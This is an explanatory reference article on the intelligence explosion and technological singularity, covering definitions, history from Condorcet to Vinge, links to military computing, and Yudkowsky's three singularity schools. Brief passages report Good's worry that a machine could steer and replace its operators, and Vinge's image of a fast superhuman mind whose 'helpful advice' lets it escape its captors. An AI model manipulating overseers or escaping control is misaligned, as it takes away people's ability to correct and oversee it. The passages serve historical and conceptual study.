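# The Intelligence Explosion and the Technological Singularity: Origins, Main Versions, and Whether Military Computing Is an Instance

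## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change becomes so fast or profound that human affairs cannot continue as we know them, or at least become unpredictable. The best-known account of how it might happen is the intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good named this process in 1965. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers now use both terms, often interchangeably. Their definitions differ enough that two people can agree a singularity is coming and mean different events.

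### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input. For example, a live microphone in front of its own loudspeaker picks up a faint noise, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks up the louder version.

The result depends on how much of the sound returns on each trip round the loop. If each trip returns 80 per cent of the sound's strength, a cough dies away, and about a tenth of it remains after ten trips. If the amplifier is turned up until each trip returns 110 per cent, the same cough grows. When the loudspeaker is three and a half metres from the microphone, sound takes roughly a hundredth of a second to cross the gap, so it goes round the loop about a hundred times a second. At that rate, the cough would be nearly fourteen thousand times as strong after one second. In a real room, the amplifier reaches its power limit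 long before that, and the audience hears a steady howl.

Much of the dispute about AI concerns the same few questions: how much improvement each round brings, what runs out first, and how long a round takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. For AI, this is the time from one system to the better one it helps to build.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the amplifier stays the same however loud the howl gets, whereas each round of an AI loop would replace the system with a new one. The strength of the loop can therefore change. It may rise because a better system does better research, or fall because the easy discoveries have been made and the remaining ones are harder.

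### The mechanism, the process and the outcome

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The process can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, it does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, despite the word "self". For example, a language model might write part of the training code for its successor, engineers might check that code, and the successor might then write a larger part of the code for the model after it.

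Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for everything from a process in which humans still do almost all the work to one in which AI does all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon fade. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, require the system to improve its capacity to improve, not just its scores on tasks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis on a different term. They note that the broadest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology humans have had, while the narrowest covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord's broad sense is the better starting point because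 it leaves how much humans still do and whether the gains last to be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

The loop would produce an intelligence explosion if its returns were strong enough. Definitions of this term also differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They gave the researchers a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially and, past a certain point, human intervention is no longer needed. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

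A machine whose capability doubles every year forever meets the growth condition given to the interviewees, since doubling at regular intervals is exponential growth. It does not meet the economists' definition, because its capability eventually passes every finite level but never reaches infinity by a particular date. For that to happen, the doublings must come closer and closer together. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, the infinite series fits within two years. Ordinary usage is looser than either definition, requiring only a runaway rise driven by machines themselves, without specifying the exact curve.

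Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly all fields. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but it is not considered a superintelligence because its ability is limited to one game. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard than outperforming individual humans. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The paper distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a machine about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called "takeoff".

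Zhang and colleagues arrange most of these terms in a chain, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the hypothesised end state. The order is useful to remember, but one step does not guarantee the next. A feedback loop can run for decades without exploding, as in the example of the quiet microphone, and an intelligence explosion can level off, possibly far above human ability, before it produces a singularity.

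Superintelligence could also arrive without the feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it: more computing power, larger models and more data; new kinds of algorithm; large groups of AI systems that together achieve what no single system can; and recursive improvement. The routes can combine, but only recursive improvement is the loop. So an argument that superintelligence is possible does not show that an intelligence explosion is possible.

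People tend to drop these distinctions in conversation. Field and colleagues report that the researchers they interviewed used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as though it followed naturally from automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would come and how quickly.

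### A word borrowed from mathematics and physics

The word "singularity" was used in mathematics before it was applied to technology. There it means a point at which an expression is undefined or stops behaving well. For example, dividing 1 by a tenth gives 10, by a hundredth gives 100, and by a millionth gives a million. The division works however close the number is to zero, but it has no answer at zero itself.

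Physicists use "singularity" for places where spacetime appears to break down, such as the centre of a typical black hole in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains the most widely accepted criterion, which is that a spacetime is singular if a traveller could follow a path that stops after a finite time, with no further spacetime to move into. No strict definition in terms of such paths has satisfied everyone, however. Many physicists take a singularity as a sign that the theory's description is failing, while others think it may point to real phenomena unlike any yet observed.

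People who study technology borrowed the mathematical idea of a singularity along with its more common interpretation in physics. Some models of AI progress produce a curve that rises to infinite capability at a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before that date, when an influence it leaves out takes over. The model can still be a good one until then, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well for many hours, even though they eventually run out of food. A forecaster can therefore use a singularity in a growth model to judge where to stop trusting the curve, but not to predict what comes after.

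The word's meaning has since changed. The glossary in *From AGI to ASI* gives it two meanings: infinite growth in finite time, and the theoretical endpoint of an unbounded takeoff or an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues add that people commonly use "the Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, even one whose growth curve has no mathematical singularity. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that the singularity had arrived, but he also described the transition as having no decisive tipping point and following a single exponential curve, which has no mathematical singularity.

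A research scientist at a leading AI company described the singularity to Field and colleagues "as an event horizon", because the scientist could not see what lay beyond it. The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from behind which no light escapes. It limits what an outside observer can see, but the theory of gravity still works there. This comparison is about the limits of human foresight, which is a different claim. People could reach that limit at modest rates of growth, if the changes were strange enough, without any quantity approaching infinity.

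### Fast, accelerating and self-feeding progress

Arguments about the singularity often start from evidence that AI is improving quickly and conclude that it is improving itself. Distinct claims about progress separate the evidence from the conclusion.

Fast progress means large gains per year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on AI hardware by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of a little over elevenfold a year in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, which they round down to ten. The individual estimates are uncertain, but any number near ten is extraordinary. Still, a quantity that multiplies by ten every year is growing at a constant percentage rate. Part of the growth comes from rising spending, and if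 spending stayed level, the elevenfold figure would fall to four and a half.

In the sense economists use, progress accelerates when the growth rate itself rises, for example from tenfold one year to twentyfold the next. In everyday speech, people also call steady exponential growth acceleration, because the absolute increase gets larger each year. Even a rising growth rate can have causes outside the technology. If governments and companies doubled the number of AI researchers and built more chip factories, progress might well speed up without any contribution from AI systems.

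Progress is self-feeding when earlier gains help to produce later ones. This is very common and need not be quick. Savings at 3 per cent earn interest on their interest, but their growth rate stays at 3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this feedback has been too weak to keep growth steady on its own, and firms have had to put in more and more research effort to maintain the pace.

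An intelligence explosion requires feedback strong enough to cause the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would still speed up if everything from outside the feedback loop, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power for training, were held fixed. Nobody can test this in practice because AI companies constantly add chips and staff, so a graph of accelerating capability cannot by itself show that the loop is the cause. Even self-sustaining acceleration might not last, because the returns from each round of improvement can weaken and growth can then slow down.

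Sienicki and Sienicki warn of a similar mistake at the scale of a single laboratory, where saving effort at one stage of research does not necessarily shorten the whole cycle. Suppose programming takes two weeks of a ten-week cycle and the other eight are spent waiting for experiments to finish. An AI system that did the programming instantly would seem revolutionary to the programmers, but it would only shorten the cycle from ten weeks to eight.

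### The military question

Armed forces use computers to find targets, steer drones and intercept missiles, and governments watch their rivals' AI research closely. This could easily lead someone to think that military computing is part of the singularity idea, perhaps even that a singularity is already under way in weapons. This reference calls that view the military-technology thesis. It is hard to assess because it can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence. The division into four meanings below is this reference's own, not an established scheme.

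- The instance claim holds that military computing is itself a case of an intelligence explosion or a singularity. An example would be a defence laboratory whose AI system designs a better AI system, which goes on to design a better one still.
- The resemblance claim holds that war is approaching a threshold of its own, like a singularity, past which humans cannot follow it. Picture two drone swarms that change tactics against each other many times a second while both commanders are still reading the first report.
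- The cause claim holds that military competition drives or speeds up an intelligence explosion. A government that fears a rival's lead might, for instance, pay its laboratories to automate AI research years before they would otherwise have done so.
- The consequence claim holds that an intelligence explosion would give whoever has it overwhelming military power. A state whose AI research outran everyone else's for a year might come out of that year with weapons its rivals could not counter.

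These claims can be true or false separately. The resemblance claim might hold even without an intelligence explosion, because software that never improves itself could still be fast enough for combat to outpace human thought. If rivalry between states hastened an explosion inside a civilian company that had never built a weapon, the cause claim would be right and the instance claim wrong. The consequence claim is conditional, so it could be correct even if its condition never comes about. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He is writing about competition in general, not armies, and a lead in AI capability would still have to be turned into enough working weapons before it could decide a war.

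## The early writers and what each of them claimed

Different people proposed the parts of this idea over about two centuries: accelerating progress, machines more intelligent than their makers, machines that build better machines, and a point past which prediction fails. Later writers have sometimes credited the early ones with more than they claimed.

### Condorcet and Campbell

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the revolutionary government in 1793 and 1794. In a 2019 article in *AI Magazine*, Mahendra Prasad argued that Condorcet, rather than anyone in the twentieth century, first put forward an intelligence explosion hypothesis. Prasad defines the hypothesis broadly, as roughly the view that accelerating growth of knowledge or technology radically changes humanity. Condorcet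 fits that definition because he expected better instruments and teaching to enlarge people's mental powers, with no fixed limit. But he described self-reinforcing progress in human thinking and made no claim about intelligent machines.

The American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell published the story "The Last Evolution" in 1932. In it, invaders from outside the solar system kill off humanity, and the machines that people built fight on and design successors superior to themselves. The idea of machines designing better machines therefore appeared in fiction before anyone had built an electronic computer. Campbell did not present it as a forecast or argue that such a process would speed up.

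lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the story beside Samuel Butler's essay *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler had warned in 1863 that machines would come to dominate their makers. In his essay, though, humans make all the improvements, and they could stop by destroying the machines, which is what he recommended.

### Turing and von Neumann

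Alan Turing, who had led the British attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher, gave a talk in 1951 titled "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He imagined the machines improving through experience and by talking to one another. He did not describe them designing better machines, and he offered no growth curve.

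John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, had come closer to the loop in lectures on automata at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He argued that above a critical size, an automaton could produce others more complex and more capable than itself, and the process could become "explosive". Below that size, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, because a machine that builds another seems to need a description of its product as well as the equipment to make it. lukeprog judges that von Neumann came very close to the intelligence explosion, but von Neumann was describing complexity. He did not say that later automata would outthink people, or that each generation would take less time than the one before.

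The word "singularity" comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long memorial article by Stanislaw Ulam about his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to him to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

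That sentence is weaker evidence of what von Neumann said than its fame suggests, because the phrase "essential singularity" could as easily be Ulam's. Ulam wrote the sentence without quotation marks, although he quoted von Neumann directly in the one just before it. He did not date the conversation or say who chose the word "singularity". "Essential singularity" is a technical term from the theory of complex functions, where it means a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. On the next page, Ulam used another term from the same branch of mathematics when he described von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation".

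Von Neumann's own essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which *Fortune* published in 1955, is a better guide to his worries. He argued that technology had begun to outgrow the planet. Nuclear weapons and, before long, deliberate changes to the climate would act on areas as large as countries or continents, while the Earth and its political units stayed the same size. He thought there was no cure for progress and that people would have to manage one crisis after another. He discussed automation as a continuation of industrial progress and did not mention machines more intelligent than people.

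Von Neumann had written about machines that produce better machines, and had at least talked about a point beyond which human affairs could not continue, but neither the essay nor Ulam's sentence connects the two ideas.

### Good in 1959 and 1962

I. J. Good connected them, or nearly did. In his later papers he traced the idea to a book review he published in 1951, but the earliest extended version comes from a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, simple learning networks inspired by the brain, and discusses the intelligence explosion only at the end.

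He argues there that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" will then clearly occur, he says, and people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines, so nobody will need to work. He thinks that whether this brings Utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

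Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. Counting from 1959, that means between about 1972 and 1989.

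Three years later, Good returned to the idea for a general audience in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he imagined the development in stages. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Much more money would get to the level of a human baby, and slightly more would get to a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science".

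Unlike the "intelligence explosion" of 1965, the explosion Good described in 1962 is in science, meaning the output of the machines. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so a single large jump in the rate of discovery would qualify. He did not say that the machines themselves would keep getting better without limit, though he thought the odds were against any ceiling on their intelligence. If there were a ceiling, he expected the explosive development to come from specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to raise it.

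The same chapter contains what may be the first published objection. In an inserted paragraph, an editor of the volume said that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is now dated, but the general point still appears in arguments about bottlenecks.

### Good's 1965 paper

People usually cite the third version. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with a sentence that sounds odd beside most later writing on the subject: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

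Good hardly argued for his opening claim. He came closest to giving a reason a few pages later, in a passage about money. An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He thought the machines might solve the problems they created as well as those that "microbes and men" had already created. He did not mention nuclear war, although a reader in 1965 might well have thought of it. He also admitted that the value might be negative, since humanity might become redundant. His opening therefore states a hope as a fact, and someone who rejects it can still accept everything he wrote about the explosion.

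Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

By definition, Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good had to explain separately how people could build one, and he did so in reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that merely equalling a person would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked the next step. He thought that if people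 could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

He concluded from the explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If the machine were not docile, the explosion would still happen, and people would urgently need to find a way to control it without its help. The condition also assumes that people will not already know how to control the machine when they build it, so they will have to ask it and trust its answer.

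In his conclusions, Good repeated the claim about the last invention but left out the condition. According to lukeprog's timeline, he returned to the matter in 1970 and explained why being ready to cut off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, ensure they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

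In the 1962 chapter, his best guess for the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine was 1978. In 1965 he forecast that one would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. The error counts against his judgement of how difficult such a machine would be to build, but it doesn't affect his conditional argument, which is about what follows once one exists.

Good's description of the machine has proved more accurate than the date he predicted. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, handle ordinary language very well, and run enormous numbers of operations in parallel. He also thought its artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, which did not happen. Most of the paper is about how such a network could store and recall meanings. The famous argument about an intelligence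 explosion takes up a few paragraphs near the beginning and a few lines at the end.

He expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he did not call it a singularity or say that intelligence would become infinite. He also gave no equation or rate for it. Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and others supplied the mathematics later.

### Vinge in 1983 and 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of machines more intelligent than people. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create such intelligences and that human history would then reach a kind of singularity, which he compared to the centre of a black hole because nobody could see through it. The piece is mainly about the limits of prediction, which concerned him as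 a science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993) recalled in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon.

The 1993 paper makes the fuller case. Vinge wrote it for a symposium sponsored by NASA and listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

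- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human mind.

Only one of Vinge's four routes is an AI project in the ordinary sense. He thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for the work on networks and interfaces, would probably be much easier than pure AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The biological route doesn't require an intelligent machine. His singularity therefore covers more than Good's explosion, and evidence that AI cannot improve itself would not alone rule it out.

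Vinge expected all four routes to have the same result. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and it may include the creation of still more intelligent beings on a still shorter timescale. He supported this with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection works through animals living or dying, whereas humans can imagine what would happen and reject a bad plan, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring a comparable change. The analogy makes a large acceleration believable, but it gives no reason to expect the acceleration to continue, and Vinge described the runaway as exponential without working out a growth curve.

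Vinge gave specific years for the event because, as someone had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it occurred before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of his four routes depend on.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought a single nerve cell might compute far more than generally believed, in which case the hardware of the time could have been ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design. There would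 be a golden age with very powerful machines, but nothing would ever wake up. In this scenario, the feedback loop fails because machines cannot take over enough of the work of designing machines.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam's wording does not establish that he did. Vinge also thought that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, not superhuman intellect, and von Neumann's 1955 essay supports this reading. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would merely have more new technology than they could absorb.

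Vinge also quoted Good's 1965 argument, but complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is a little unfair, because Good had written about extermination in 1959 and about human redundancy in the paper Vinge was quoting. They differed in how confident they were that people could control such a machine. Good hoped it would be docile, while Vinge thought confining it was impractical.

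To explain why, he distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is much like a human mind but runs faster. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. While the captors spent one minute on a question, the prisoner would have nearly two years to work on an answer. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually come up with helpful advice that would also lead to escape.

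Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind from a human one, though he found it hard to say how. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. If speed alone cannot turn a dog into a person, then a sped-up human mind may not be the limit of intelligence. Vinge thought that most speculation had relied on the weak model, and that the strong one was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

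Good's definition covers both, since it requires only that the machine far surpass every person. The difference matters for the feedback loop. A faster mind of the same quality shortens the generation time, at least for the part of each round spent thinking, but it does not necessarily find designs that humans could never have found, however long they had.

### The military settings

Several of these men worked for armed forces or for agencies that served them. Von Neumann's connection was the most public. According to Ulam, von Neumann joined the United States Atomic Energy Commission in October 1954. He gave up every other commitment except the chairmanship of the ICBM Committee, which dealt with long-range nuclear missiles. He published "Can We Survive Technology?" while holding both posts.

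Ulam worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. On 30 December 1957 he wrote on its letterhead to Robert Oppenheimer, its wartime director, that he was sending a draft of the memorial article. He described the draft as hasty and asked for comments. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The papers survive in an archive at the Institute for Advanced Study, which Oppenheimer was directing when Ulam wrote to him. The draft already contains the singularity sentence exactly as Ulam later published it, although he revised other sentences nearby (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

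Good's connection to military computing was secret for decades. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents. In May 1941 Good joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he worked under Turing on naval Enigma messages. From September 1943 he worked under Max Newman on a German teleprinter cipher that the British called Tunny. There he used Colossus, a machine that compiled statistics on intercepted messages at very high speed. He also helped write the internal history of the Tunny work, which was published seventy years later as *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015). He worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, from 1948 to 1959.

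By Zabell's dates, Good was still at GCHQ when he gave the IBM lecture, but the printed report lists his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service. He worked at the Admiralty Research Laboratory from 1959 to 1962, when his chapter on the social implications of AI appeared.

The 1965 paper contains one visible trace of this career, a line thanking a Mrs Euthie Anthony "of IDA" for the typing. IDA was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that five American research institutions founded in 1956 to work on problems for the defence establishment. Its newest division did cryptologic research for the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, according to the agency's technical journal (NSA, 1961). The division worked at Princeton, in a building the university had named after von Neumann.

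Zabell lists Good as a consultant to the institute from 1962 to 1964. Good finished the first draft of his paper in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so he very probably wrote it while working there. His role at the institute is less certain. His record would have made him an obvious recruit for the codebreaking division, but the institute also did other defence work, and a typist's name is not enough to show which work he did.

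Turing had done the same kind of war work. Condorcet, Campbell and Vinge had no comparable role, and NASA, which sponsored Vinge's symposium, is a civilian agency.

### Whether the settings shaped the idea

Von Neumann's route from war work to self-building machines is documented. According to Ulam, von Neumann studied shock waves and fluid flow from the beginning of the Second World War. Existing methods could not solve the equations, and he thought numerical calculation was the most promising way to get a feeling for them. This drew him to electronic computers, then to a general theory of automata and the workings of the nervous system. Without the war he might have come to automata later, or not at all. But the result about critical size applies to any machine that builds machines, whatever the machines are for.

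The early writers may have taken some of their vocabulary from the atomic bomb. In a lump of uranium below the critical size, each splitting atom triggers on average less than one other, so the reaction dies out, while above that size it grows. Von Neumann used the words "critical size" and "explosive" in 1949, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile in 1950, and Good used "critical size" and "explosion" together in 1959. Nuclear chain reactions were the most famous runaway process of the time, so these writers probably had them in mind. But the idea they borrowed, a threshold, also applies to other runaway processes, such as the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker.

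Good's codebreaking had a deeper influence on his 1965 paper, through a technical theory of meaning that few people now read. At Bletchley, Turing had taught him to compare hypotheses with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one over another. Zabell shows that after the war Good published many such methods without revealing where they came from. In the 1965 paper, Good used the same quantity, which he called the weight of evidence, to represent the meaning of a statement inside an artificial brain, but he used no statistics in his argument for the intelligence explosion.

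In 1962 Good wrote openly about the Cold War. He feared that rival machines would come into conflict and wanted a single machine under United Nations control. If America and Russia built the first two, he cheerfully suggested, the machines might hold a summit conference and decide to join together. The intelligence explosion does not depend on these politics. lukeprog's timeline credits the argument about an arms race to build such machines to two other writers, both in 1966: Dennis Feltham Jones, in his novel *Colossus*, and Cade. In 1993 Vinge listed military advantage alongside economic and artistic advantage.

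Good named science fiction as the predecessor of his intelligence explosion, and thought it curious that people so seldom made the point elsewhere. Campbell's story shows that the core of the idea predates Los Alamos and Bletchley Park. Military work seems to have introduced some of these men to computers and probably gave them a metaphor, but there is little sign that it gave them the argument.

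Even if Good had arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion by watching Colossus, military computing would still not be an instance of one. To be an instance, a system must contribute to the improvement loop, and Colossus only counted patterns in German messages. Engineers designed it, and producing a hundred times as many counts would not have brought it any closer to designing its own successor.

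One of the methods that Good and Turing developed during the war became a way of estimating, from a sample, how common different species are. Ecologists who use it are not breaking codes, despite its origin. Likewise, if a defence laboratory ran a genuine self-improving loop, it would be an instance of an intelligence explosion even if every early writer on the subject had been a pacifist.

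## Three versions of the singularity

In "Three Major Singularity Schools", the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mixing up three different ideas of the Singularity. The first is accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The second is the event horizon, or limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky credited to Vinge. The third is the intelligence explosion, which he credited to Good and also believed in himself. He gave each idea a core claim and a stronger claim that supporters often add. He thought the core claims supported one another but the stronger claims tended to contradict one another.

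### What each version claims

**Accelerating change.** The core claim is that change speeds up because technology helps to produce more technology. On this view, people underestimate future change because they tend to expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, with fair precision. The core claim would be false if change across many fields stopped speeding up for several decades while people worked on it as hard as ever. The strong claim is easier to test, because forecasters can record their predicted dates and compare them with what happens.

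**A limit to prediction.** Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be much stranger than most science fiction. According to the strong claim, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as it is. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level. Vinge's claim that "our old models must be discarded" is slightly weaker.

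The core claim would be false if superhuman minds arrived and life went on much as before. The strong claim would be false if even one detailed forecast of the world after their arrival came true for the reasons the forecaster gave. The chess example suggests that the strong claim goes too far. A spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat a beginner, because they know what it is built to achieve. Perhaps nobody would know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, but then that ignorance would be an obstacle to prediction, as well as its greater intelligence.

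**The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence is the source of technology. The core claim is that once technology can create minds more intelligent than any existing human, those minds can improve intelligence further, creating a feedback loop. This does not strictly require AI. Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, that progress moves from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors, and that superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

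The core claim would be false if more intelligent minds proved no better at improving minds. The strong claim could fail even if each improvement led to another. If each were only 0.8 times as large as the one before, the total would level off at five times the first improvement.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) made a case for an intelligence explosion without assuming Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or any other exponential trend. Forethought's later *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip design, or software, chip design and chip production.

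### Where the strong claims conflict

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by about 2045, and he repeated the later date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). If he is right about 2029, the strong version of the intelligence explosion implies that machines would then take over the work of designing machines, and progress would soon far outpace the earlier trend. A forecast of 2045 based on extending that trend would be years too late. If progress instead followed the trend smoothly through 2029 and on to 2045, that would be good evidence against an abrupt upswing, because human-level machines would have arrived without suddenly speeding it up.

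Dated forecasts conflict with the limit to prediction only when they describe what happens beyond that limit. Vinge could consistently say that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, because the arrival itself comes before the limit. Kurzweil's forecasts go well past it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) predicts that a computer with the capacity of all human brains combined will cost $1,000 by around 2049 and one cent by around 2059. Kurzweil knew the objection and answered that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. Yet in 2024 he explained that he uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change with our present intelligence, which combines the limit to prediction with dates taken from another version.

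Believers in an intelligence explosion have a similar difficulty with the limit on predicting what superhuman minds will do, because they predict that the first such minds will quickly build better ones.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his account, evolution uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially, and he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which makes the exponential rate itself rise. Any particular technique eventually reaches its limits, and a new one replaces it.

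His best evidence is a plot of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reckoning, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive kinds of hardware, from the electromechanical devices of the 1890 American census to integrated circuits, so Moore's law covers only the latest part of the trend.

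He then wrote that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This is much harder to check. Engineers can measure calculations per second, but there is no agreed unit of technical progress.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, noticed that Kurzweil's model oddly assumes spending on computation grows on a fixed exponential schedule, however much knowledge grows. If greater knowledge also brought in more resources, as Kurzweil's own argument suggests it should, the model would reach infinity at a finite date, though Kurzweil has always said that growth will stay finite.

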